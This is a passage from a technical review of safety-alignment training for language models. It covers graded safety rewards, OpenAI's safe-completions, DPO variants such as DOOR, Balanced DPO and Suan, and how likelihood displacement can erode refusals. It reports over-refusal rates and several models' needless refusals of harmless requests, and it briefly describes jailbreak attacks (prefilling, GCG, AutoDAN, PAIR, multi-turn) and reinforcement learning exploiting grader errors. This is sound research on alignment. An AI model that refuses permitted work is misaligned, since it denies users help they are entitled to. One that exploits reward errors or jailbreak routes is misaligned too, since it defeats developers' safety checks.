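With these scores, training pushes D down about twice as hard as C and slightly raises the harmless B. D is as helpful as A, but its safety score is zero, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for its harm, whereas in Safe RLHF's weighted sum enough helpfulness could.

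Multiplying the scores rules out that trade only when safety is exactly zero. If C were a polished letter to the inspector that scored 1 for helpfulness and a borderline 0.5 for safety, its reward would be 0.5, higher than B's. Near the boundary, the formula still trades some safety for helpfulness, although the paper describes the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the policy.

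The reward distinguishes borderline responses from clear violations, but it doesn't distinguish a clear minor violation from a catastrophic one. C's false excuse may be minor, but a grader could reasonably call it a definite violation, and it would then score zero like D. The penalty is also limited, because a harmful response can lose only the credit for its own helpfulness. Subtracting a fixed amount for each level of severity, as in the extension of SafeDPO's penalty to severity levels, would make the gap between C and D grow with the difference in their severity.

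### Credit for indirect help

A product gives zero to D, but also to a perfectly safe response that helps nobody. Suppose the manager asks outright how to dump the waste unnoticed, and the model produces two kinds of refusal along with C and D:

| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with no explanation | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Refusal that explains how to cut treatment costs legally | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.33 |
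| C (mildly harmful) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | +0.01 |
| D (seriously harmful) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |

The constructive refusal scores well above D because it gets credit for indirect help. Without that credit, both refusals would score zero and training would push up only C. As the constructive refusal becomes more common, the average reward rises, and training then pushes C down too.

The bare refusal still has the same reward as D, so a model that can't write a constructive refusal gets no more reward for a bare one than for D. The scheme also depends on the helpfulness grader recognising a good refusal. If it gave the constructive one 0.1 instead of 0.5, the mildly harmful response would have the highest reward of the four. A minimum helpfulness score of, say, 0.2 for every safe response would put a bare refusal above C and D, but it would also give some credit for refusing harmless questions.

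### What OpenAI's comparisons found

OpenAI compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had a set-up similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, but one received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability.

The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illicit activity, with four responses per prompt. A reasoning model judged whether each response was safe and, if it was, rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use (where the purpose is unclear) and malicious.

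In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about the same on other prompts, except for a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

Helpfulness rose by more than a full point on malicious prompts in the controlled pair, but much of that gain comes from the rating scale, which scores a bare refusal 1, a response with safety education 2, and one with concrete alternatives 3. A model that replaces bare refusals with constructive ones therefore gains a point or two by definition. The gain shows that the training taught the model to redirect users, but it doesn't show whether users value the redirection.

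Human reviewers provide some evidence on that. Three to five of them independently compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote each response.

| Measure | Refusal training, controlled | Safe-completion, controlled | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |
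| Average safety rating, 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

The preference for the more constructive responses is clear, but the gains in safety are modest. In the controlled pair, the average safety rating rose by 0.06 on a three-point range, which is statistically significant.

### How serious the remaining failures were

OpenAI measured severity by having a reasoning model, which was not given the safety policy, rate the potential harm of each response as negligible, low, moderate or high. The rating combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. Among the unsafe responses, safe-completion training shifted ratings in both pairs from moderate and high towards low and negligible.

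The clearest figures come from 620 prompts about biological risks. GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were rated moderately or highly harmful in 14.7 per cent of cases (11.0 per cent moderate and 3.7 per cent high), compared with 42.7 per cent for o3's.

A model can lower this kind of percentage just by adding mild failures. For every 100 unsafe answers from o3, about 190 extra mild ones would bring its figure down to 14.7 per cent without removing any serious ones. However, GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall than o3, so its rate of moderate or high harm per prompt must have been more than 65 per cent lower. But these are two very different models. In the controlled pair, safety on the biological prompts stayed about the same and helpfulness rose by roughly half a point.

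The human ratings also suggest that failures became milder, though by a smaller amount. The share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair. The share rated unsafe at all, including borderline cases, fell by roughly a quarter and a third. The proportion of failures that were clearly unsafe therefore fell by only about an eighth in the controlled pair and a quarter in the production pair.

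The controlled pair is good evidence for safe-completion training as a whole, but it can't isolate the effect of the graded safety score, because the supervised examples, the focus on outputs and the credit for indirect help also changed. A model that has learned to redirect users may give less dangerous detail when it fails, even if it was trained with safety scores of only 0 or 1. Repeating the training with every safety score rounded to 0 or 1 would show how much the intermediate values contribute.

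### Signs of continued use in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes the move from hard refusals to safe-completions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* both describe their models' safety measures as similar to those of earlier models in the series, which is an indirect sign that OpenAI has kept using safe-completions.

OpenAI was still using the term in September, when its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a section headed "Safe Completions". The section's main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, uses a similar pass-or-fail measure. C and D would each count as one failure on these tests, so the results can't show whether failures are becoming milder. The training reward may well still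 grade severity, but the heading is only weak evidence that it does.

Refusal also remains important for the most dangerous requests. In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI lists trained refusals as one layer of protection. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Sol refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99 per cent of safe ones. In a refusal rate, a harmless general answer to a high-risk prompt counts the same as detailed instructions.

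### A reward model that learns from stricter and looser rules

Developers who want to penalise responses by severity need a model that can grade severity. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University and Meta fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do this. The model takes a conversation and a set of safety rules in plain language, then gives the last response a safety score between 0 and 1. Developers can change the rules without retraining the model.

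The researchers wanted the model to learn severity without new human labels, so they created pairs of rules that differ in strictness:

1. A language model lists types of violation within a category and orders them by severity.
2. It writes rules that prohibit only the worst types, then stricter rules that also prohibit milder ones.
3. A safety classifier applies each rule to real conversations that contain violations.
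4. The team keeps a pair only if the stricter rule catches nearly everything that the looser one does. A statistical test has to put that share above 95 per cent.

For the factory manager, a loose rule might prohibit only the poisoning of water supplies, while a strict one also prohibits deceiving inspectors. D breaks both rules and C breaks only the strict one. Training then teaches the model to give the same response a lower safety score under the stricter rule. (The loss as printed has the subtraction the other way round and would teach the opposite, which is presumably a slip.)

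Most of the reward-modelling pairs, about 198,000 of 281,000, therefore compare two rules rather than two responses. The other 83,000 come from the Safe RLHF data. The researchers also trained the model to classify responses as safe or unsafe. For some of these examples they invented extra rules, some of which the response broke.

They tested whether the model could pick the safer option in each pair, where guessing would be right half the time:

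| Model | Rules, BeaverTails conversations | Rules, WildGuardMix conversations | Responses, Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 65.1% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 64.0% | 58.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.5% | 59.8% | 64.2% |
| New model, without severity pairs or invented rules | 58.3% | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| New model, with severity pairs only | 76.2% | 65.7% | 76.6% |
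| New model, with both | 78.2% | 64.8% | 76.3% |

The severity pairs account for nearly all the improvement. Adding them raised accuracy by 18, 8 and 11 points on the three tests, while the invented rules changed it by at most two points. The 11-point gain on Safe RLHF is the most interesting because it suggests that learning to compare rules also helps the model compare responses. The two rule tests are less demanding, since the same procedure produced both the training and test pairs. Even so, the full model gets more than a third of the WildGuardMix pairs wrong.

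The invented rules matter more for adapting to unfamiliar policies. On CoSApien, a benchmark with unusual safety rules, they raised F1 for classifying responses (a score that reflects both missed violations and false alarms) from 0.815 to 0.946. On two of the three datasets, they also improved calibration, meaning how well the scores work as probabilities, more than the severity pairs did, although Jiang and colleagues credit the severity pairs with most of the improvement. On BeaverTails, for example, the severity pairs reduced the calibration error from 0.056 to 0.049, and the invented rules then reduced it to 0.017. Calibration matters for a reward like OpenAI's because the product depends on the size of the safety score as well as the order of the responses.

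### From scores back to pairs

Jiang and colleagues used their model to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, again multiplying safety by helpfulness. They did this with reinforcement learning and also with a loss on pairs, which shows how graded scores can enter the kind of training that DPO uses:

$$\ell=\left(\log\frac{s_w h_w}{s_l h_l}-(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\right)^2$$

The gap in implicit reward between the winner and the loser should equal the logarithm of the ratio of their scores. With the values assumed earlier, A should lead B by 0.8 and C by 1.6. If D's safety score were 0.01, A should lead it by 4.6, but a score of exactly zero would make the target gap infinite. Like BFPO, this loss sets a target for each gap, but its target grows with severity and with the difference in helpfulness. A bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.01 would also be almost as far below A as D is, so the weakness of the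 product carries over to pairs.

The researchers tested both methods under five sets of rules, for customers such as a film producer and a game developer. With pairs, the new reward model led to average scores of 0.88 for safety and 4.30 for helpfulness, slightly better than the 0.87 and 4.12 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reward model. With reinforcement learning, the new reward model led to much higher average helpfulness (4.80 compared with 3.61) but lower average safety (0.81 compared with 0.90), and safety was lower under all five sets of rules.

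Jiang and colleagues see this as a better balance, because the other reward model made Mistral too cautious. They are right if balance is measured by the product of the two scores, but that product could also favour a less safe model if the increase in helpfulness is large enough. Knowing how severe the extra failures were would help to settle whether this was a good trade-off, but an average safety score doesn't show that.

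### Who sets the scale

OpenAI's safety score depends on a policy that the company writes for each type of harm. For illicit behaviour, the company changed the central test from whether the user sought advice on wrongdoing to whether the response would make harmful action materially easier. Under the new test, a model may give an overview of how car thieves work but not detailed instructions. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already agreed on the policy, and treat how to reach that agreement as outside their scope.

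In OpenAI's tests, a reasoning model rates severity. The grading prompt lists the type, likelihood and seriousness of the harm as factors to consider, but it gives no examples and no rule for combining them, so the scale depends largely on the model's own judgement. PKU-SafeRLHF's severity labels depend more on how many people an answer could harm, so the same response could be severe on one scale and moderate on the other.

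Letting developers write the rules gives them more, but not complete, control. Jiang and colleagues tested this on violations from BeaverTails. Under a strict rule, their model marked 84 per cent of responses unsafe. Removing the relevant rule lowered that only to about 72 per cent, while explicitly permitting the content lowered it to about 14 per cent. The model had kept much of the idea of harm it learned from its training data.

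### How well graders agree

There is little evidence on how well judgements of severity agree. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* doesn't report how often its human reviewers agreed, or how closely the severity grader matched human ratings. Jiang and colleagues had two members of their team check 100 pairs of rules and found 85 per cent agreement with the intended order. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between the two people beyond chance, was 0.7. This is reasonably good, but they were judging which of two rules was stricter, after a filter had removed doubtful pairs. Judging which of two responses would do more harm is probably harder, and Safe RLHF's annotators often disagreed about it.

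Graders do better on narrow questions, so Mu and colleagues broke their policy into small yes-or-no questions. On 518 responses labelled by hand, their largest grader answered these correctly about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a medium-sized one. A severity scale could use similar questions, such as whether a response names a target, gives quantities or explains how to avoid detection. Someone would still have to decide how much each answer should count.

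Human annotators can introduce their own biases. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some favoured responses about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere.

Grading errors matter most when the harmful response is useful. If a grader mistakenly gives D a safety score of 0.5, its reward rises from 0 to 0.45 and passes B's. The same mistake with a useless harmful response would change its reward very little. Reinforcement learning may also find and repeat responses that exploit such errors. Jiang and colleagues say they did not specifically study this problem.

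### Whether to rank harmful responses at all

Zou and colleagues' objection to full-ranking losses applies to any method that ranks C above D. SafeDPO drops such pairs altogether. On this view, training a model to rank C above D is useless at best and at worst makes C more likely.

Ranking them is useful because real models fail. Human reviewers still rated about a tenth of GPT-5 Thinking's responses to illicit prompts unsafe, so it matters whether those responses resemble C or D. Suppose 1,000 dangerous prompts produce ten responses like C and ten like D, and severity grading changes this to 27 like C and three like D. Failures have risen by half, but total harm has fallen if D does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as C. Instructions for poisoning a town's water easily meet that condition. OpenAI's controlled comparison may include a small example of this trade-off, since the paper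 suggests that the extra failures on malicious prompts about illicit activity were probably less severe.

Much of the disagreement depends on what training compares C with. In a pair where C beats D, the loss always pushes C's implicit reward up. With scored responses, training pushes C up only if its reward is above the average for the prompt. When A and B are also present, training pushes C down, but less than D. If the model produces only C and D, with rewards of 0.18 and 0, the average is 0.09 and C goes up, so reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the objection entirely. Adding a safe and constructive response to every group would usually correct this.

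Pairwise training could also separate C from D without treating C as a winner, by comparing each with A and requiring a larger safety margin for D. This would keep the information about severity and meet Zou and colleagues' objection, provided that the graders can reliably tell C from D and at least one safe response is available.

A harder problem for severity grading is that mild failures can add up. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* notes that people who try to get around safety training often start with general discussion and then push for materials, quantities and other specifics. If a model reveals a little in each of several answers, each answer may count as a low-severity failure even though together they amount to D. A grader that scores each response without looking at the earlier ones would give most of them a good score.

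## When pushing rejected responses down damages safe ones

Most of the methods so far change how hard training pushes each rejected response down. The probability a rejected response loses has to go to other text, and DPO's loss does not determine which text, so it can go to something worse. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (October 2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and both then refused far fewer of them than before.

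### A loss that fixes the gap but not the level

Razin and colleagues call the underlying problem likelihood displacement. During training, the probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. Several teams had already noticed this. It can happen because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Adding the same amount to both leaves the loss unchanged, as Guo, Li and Chen (2025) point out in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*.

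Suppose the factory manager asks outright how to dump the waste, and the model has only three possible responses. Raters prefer a refusal that explains the legal options to a curt refusal, and DPO trains on that pair with $\beta$ at 0.1. The table shows two ways it could turn out:

| | Before training | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with legal options (preferred) | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
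| Curt refusal (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| D, instructions for dumping the waste | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Both outcomes make the preferred refusal about 100 times as likely as the curt one, up from twice as likely, so they have the same loss. In the bad outcome, the preferred refusal is half as likely as before, and the model gives D 70 per cent of the time. D was not in the training pair, so the loss does not penalise its rise.

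Guo and colleagues trace the problem to a shortcut in how DPO computes its loss. The full loss, computed over every possible response, includes a term that keeps the whole distribution near the reference model. In practice, DPO computes this term only for the labelled pair, so it constrains the two responses' probabilities relative to each other but not their overall level. Guo and colleagues propose treating all the unlabelled responses as one group and including that group in the term. This adds almost no computation, because the group's probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. In the example, the term would then reflect D's rise from 0.10 to 0.70. When there are many unlabelled responses, the term controls only their total probability, so a dangerous response could still gain probability at the expense of a harmless one.

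### Why training on "No" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues first studied displacement in the simplest case they could find. A model read a statement and gave a one-token answer saying whether it agreed. They trained it with DPO on one prompt, with one preferred and one rejected token. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Pair | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
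|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Mainly forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", but also "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", but also "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |

The fall in the last row is one of the largest, but it does no damage because the probability moves to other spellings of the same answer. The harmful cases are pairs whose two tokens mean nearly the same thing. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many examples or tokens, or the supervised fine-tuning beforehand. None of these is necessary, since displacement also happens with one example, one token and no fine-tuning.

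This happens because of how a model computes the probability of each possible next token. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and stores another list for each token. The more closely a token's list lines up with the hidden embedding, as measured by their inner product, the more probable the token is. Training the model to prefer No over Never moves the hidden embedding in the direction of No's list minus Never's, which cancels out whatever the two lists have in common.

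In a simplified example, each answer is represented by two numbers, the first standing for negation: No is (2, 1), Never is (2.5, −1) and Yes is (−2, 1.5). No minus Never is (−0.5, 2), which contains almost none of the negation. The inner product of this difference is 1 with No, −3.25 with Never and 4 with Yes, so adding it to the hidden embedding favours Yes most. If the probabilities start at 0.85 for No, 0.10 for Never and 0.05 for Yes, adding it once changes them to 0.46, 0.001 and 0.54. No is now far more likely than Never, as the loss requires, but Yes is the most likely answer.

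Real models use lists of thousands of numbers, and training changes the tokens' lists as well. Razin and colleagues prove that, at each moment of training on a single pair of tokens, other tokens still gain according to how well their lists line up with the difference between the pair's lists.

### Training on two refusals

The main experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most dangerous requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal ranked above a non-refusal, and when both answers were of the same kind, a general reward model chose the preferred one.

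Because the models were already fairly cautious, both responses were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the dangerous prompts. Most of the rejected responses were therefore safe, and were rejected only because the reward model scored the other refusal higher. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the same prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

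Like "No" and "Never", two refusals differ mostly in style, so the update can favour one style over the other while making refusal itself less likely. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals did not cause the effect.

Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of refusals and pairs of non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases. The fall is less surprising for the non-refusal pairs, because even the preferred response in those pairs fails to refuse. SafeDPO would drop pairs of harmful answers but keep the pairs of refusals, which also lowered refusal rates here.

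### Finding the risky pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The model produces one hidden embedding before each token of a response. If $\mathbf{H}_w$ is the sum of these for the preferred response and $\mathbf{H}_l$ is the sum for the rejected one, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle \mathbf{H}_w,\mathbf{H}_l\rangle-\lVert \mathbf{H}_w\rVert^2$$

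where the first term is the inner product of the two sums and the second is the squared length of the preferred one. A higher score means that the model represents the responses as more alike, and the theory predicts that the preferred response will lose more probability.

To test this, the team ranked the pairs by score in UltraFeedback and in another general dataset, AlpacaFarm. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group. On UltraFeedback, each higher-scoring group showed more displacement than the one below it. In the lowest-scoring groups, preferred responses became more likely, as developers would expect. Two simpler measures did not predict displacement: the number of edits that turn one response into the other, and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings.

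The raw score also depends on length. Hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products, so lengthening the rejected response increases the first term without changing the second. The team corrected for length before using the score on the refusal data.

They then trained only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores. Refusal rates rose instead of falling, and rose more than when they kept all the data and added a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. The method therefore requires discarding at least 85 per cent of the data, which is feasible when a model can generate more pairs cheaply but expensive when people have to label them.

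Most of the pairs the filter keeps contain one refusal and one non-refusal. A harm label could sort the data in much the same way, by keeping only pairs with one safe and one harmful response. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many models caused no displacement either.

These tests measure only refusal, and Razin and colleagues did not try to preserve helpfulness. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so the higher refusal rates after filtering don't show that the models had learned which requests to refuse.

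### Near-misses by reward and by representation

Hard preference sampling gives more weight to rejected responses whose reward is close to that of the preferred response. The CHES score measures how close the two responses are in the model's representation, and responses can be close by one measure but not the other. For example, a polite refusal and a clear explanation of water reuse may receive the same reward but share almost no wording. Adding one illegal step to the explanation may barely change its representation, yet greatly lower its reward if the reward model detects the step.

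On openly dangerous prompts, the two kinds of closeness are likely to coincide. A reward model that judges safety well will give most of its top scores to refusals. If a developer samples 100 responses and prefers to train on the highest-scoring rejected response, training will often compare one refusal with another, and such comparisons made Gemma and Llama less safe. Zou and colleagues' main measure, the reward margin, would not reveal this loss of safety, because it would improve even in the bad outcome in the table above.

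Computing CHES scores takes one pass of the model over the data, so a developer could use reward to choose near-misses, then discard those with high CHES scores.

With that combination, the pair containing the copy of A with an illegal step would probably have a high CHES score too, so the filter would remove it, even though few pairs show more clearly what makes a response unsafe. It may be better to keep such pairs and add a term that raises the probability of the preferred response, although that term helped less than filtering in the refusal experiment.

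Comparing A with D avoids much of this problem because they share little besides the topic. This is a reason to favour large score gaps in safety training, whether or not the score measures harm.

### DOOR: separate terms for refusal and harm

Displacement can also occur when a pair contains one safe and one harmful response, rather than two refusals. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with DPO on such pairs in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. After a harmful opening, the trained model gave the words of the safe response a lower probability than the original model did.

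One paper argues that DPO suppresses harmful responses more than it teaches refusal. Its formula gives both sides of a pair the same weight, so the imbalance must come from elsewhere. One likely source is that a refusal with a probability of 0.5 can at most become twice as likely, while the harmful response can become a million times less likely. Most of the growth in the gap between their log-probabilities can then come from suppressing the harmful response.

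The equal weights cause a different problem, because they shrink together even if only the harmful response's probability has changed. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, as in the experiments, and the harmful response becomes 22,000 times less likely while the refusal's probability stays the same. DPO's push towards the refusal then drops to 1.3 per cent of its starting strength.

Their alternative is dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), which Zhao and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025. It gives each side its own term:

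$$\ell_{\mathrm{DOOR}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x\oplus y_{h,<k})-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_s$ is the safe response and $y_h$ is the harmful one. The left-hand term trains the model to refuse even after reading the opening words of the harmful response, $y_{h,<k}$. The team adds these words to the prompt and varies their number at random. The term's effect weakens only as the refusal becomes nearly certain. The right-hand term makes the harmful response less likely, and its effect fades once that response is unlikely. To protect the model's general ability, the team gives these two terms only a fifth of the weight in the total loss and gives the rest to ordinary instruction examples.

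A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the most important tokens in a refusal, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing a safety-trained model with the reference model. A token that is 32 times as likely under the safety-trained model as under the reference model gets twice the normal weight.

The table gives the March 2025 preprint's results for Llama-3-8B. The first four columns show how often each attack succeeded. A prefilling attack starts the model's answer with harmful words, and GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. AutoDAN searches for readable prompts that get past the model's defences, and multi-turn attacks build up to the harmful request over several messages.

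| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Refusal examples only | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

The DPO run also used the added harmful openings, so the comparison with DOOR is reasonably fair. Training on refusal examples alone, with no rejected responses, beats DPO by 14 percentage points on prefilling and does about as well on GCG and AutoDAN. Adding the term against harmful responses lowers the success rates of GCG and AutoDAN by another four or five points. On Gemma-2-2B, prefilling attacks succeeded 6.0 per cent of the time after DPO, 1.0 per cent after training on refusals alone and 0.9 per cent with DOOR. Pushing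 harmful responses down helps, but much of the protection comes from training directly on what the model should write instead.

None of the methods did much against multi-turn attacks on Llama, where DPO made no difference.

The XSTest column is hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues describe it as refusals of benign questions, but 40.9 per cent is a very high rate for the original model. A model that refused all of XSTest's dangerous questions and none of its harmless ones would refuse 44.4 per cent of the full set, so if the team counted all 450 questions, the column doesn't measure over-refusal. They also report that longer training often reduced these refusals while improving resistance to attacks, which suggests that the two aims need not conflict.

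### Balanced DPO: a different strength for each side

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a separate team at Beihang University, adjust the two sides of the pair instead of separating them. They argue in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* that a model often "comprehends" one response in a pair better than the other, then overfits to that response. They measure comprehension by mutual information, $I(x,y)$, which estimates how much seeing the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token.

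Balanced DPO multiplies the log-ratio of each response by a weight:

$$\lambda_w=\frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}+I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}},\qquad \lambda_l=\frac{2\,I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}+I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}$$

The better-understood response gets the smaller weight. The value of $\alpha$ that worked best was 1.5. At that value, if the preferred response has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, the preferred response gets a weight of 0.52 and the rejected response gets 1.48. Another factor keeps the overall strength of each update the same as in DPO.

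On dangerous prompts, the two models the team examined tended to have higher mutual information with the safe response than with the harmful one. Balanced DPO will therefore usually weaken the push towards the refusal and strengthen the push against the harmful response. DOOR does nearly the opposite, continuing to push towards the refusal after its push against the harmful response has faded.

Unequal weights also change how displacement affects the loss. Under DPO, the loss stays the same if the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fall equally. When the rejected response has the larger weight, the same fall reduces the loss, so training would favour it. The paper's training curves show the reward margin, which could not reveal such a fall.

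The results are still good. The team trained three models on 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Half of the pairs were for dangerous prompts, and in those the preferred response was always safe and the rejected one unsafe. The figures are the percentage of risky requests that each model handled safely. StrongReject is a set of harmful requests, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite a request until it succeeds.

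| Model | Training | StrongReject | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | DPO | 84.03% | 93.54% | 76% |
| | SafeDPO | 86.50% | 90.91% | 68% |
| | Balanced DPO | 92.01% | 98.59% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 70.29% | 65.25% | 72% |
| | SafeDPO | 72.20% | 46.67% | 78% |
| | Balanced DPO | 73.48% | 81.82% | 80% |
| Vicuna-7B | DPO | 78.85% | 90.51% | 56% |
| | SafeDPO | 80.51% | 79.19% | 52% |
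| | Balanced DPO | 85.62% | 90.91% | 58% |

Balanced DPO scores best on every measure for every model, but some of its leads are small. The attack tests used only 25 prompts for GCG and 50 for PAIR, so a two-point lead on PAIR is a difference of one prompt. In the ablation on Qwen, the weights alone raised the StrongReject score from 84.03 to 85.30 per cent, and the scaling factor alone raised it to 86.58. Together they raised it to 92.01, so much of the benefit seems to come from combining them.

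The table also happens to test SafeDPO's safety margin. Safe responses were already preferred to unsafe ones on the dangerous prompts, so SafeDPO had no pairs to swap and the margin was its main difference from DPO. Compared with DPO, SafeDPO improved the StrongReject score by about two points on each model but made every model more vulnerable to GCG, by 19 points on Mistral. Widening the gap between safe and unsafe responses in the training pairs therefore does not guarantee better resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

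In another experiment that supports the same point, the team split the training pairs into halves with small and large differences in mutual information, then trained with ordinary DPO on each half. Training on the large-difference half produced wider reward margins, but the small-difference half produced the safer Mistral model, by 1.28 percentage points on StrongReject and 4 on XSTest.

Balanced DPO preserved scores in mathematics and factual knowledge. But the team used only the dangerous questions from XSTest, so the paper doesn't show whether the method made the models refuse harmless requests.

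### Suan: less pressure after the pair is learned

Cherednichenko and Klypa tested over-refusal more widely. Their September 2026 method, Suan, limits how far training can push the two responses apart and penalises movement away from the reference model:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{Suan}}=-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l)+\tau\big)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\Big(\tfrac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big)$$

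Every probability here depends on the prompt $x$, which the notation omits. The preference term uses the model's current probabilities, whereas DPO uses their change from the reference model. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore gets almost no push, even at the start of training. The constant $\tau$, which the team set to 1, has the opposite sign to SafeDPO's safety margin, so it ends the push sooner, while SafeDPO's margin prolongs it.

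Suan's preference weight falls to 0.05 when the winner is seven times as likely as the loser, whereas the corresponding weight in DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1 falls that far only when the odds have shifted by a factor of about six trillion.

The penalty deals with displacement directly. If the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fall by 10, DPO's loss stays the same but Suan's rises by 0.86. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Gemma-2, the probability of preferred responses fell sharply under DPO and SafeDPO but not under Suan.

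They compared the methods on base models from eight families: Mistral, Falcon-3, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2, Qwen-3, Yi-1.5, DeepSeek and OLMo-3. They first trained each model to follow instructions, then trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the appendix's figures averaged over the eight models. Harmful output is the share of malicious prompts that got an unsafe answer, averaged over four benchmarks. Quality is a score from 1 to 5 given by a language model, averaged over three benchmarks. OR-Bench and the part of XSTest used here consist of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

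| Training | Harmful output | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.05 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.69 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.98 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.70 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.16 |

Suan has the best quality score, and it over-refuses about as often as IPO while producing less than half as much harmful output. However, it produced more harmful output than DPO in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and safety benchmark, and more than SafeDPO in all 32, although the abstract claims "superior safety alignment". On Qwen-3, for example, the Suan model gave harmful answers to 10.6 per cent of HarmBench prompts, compared with 2.3 per cent for DPO and 7.6 per cent for SafeDPO.

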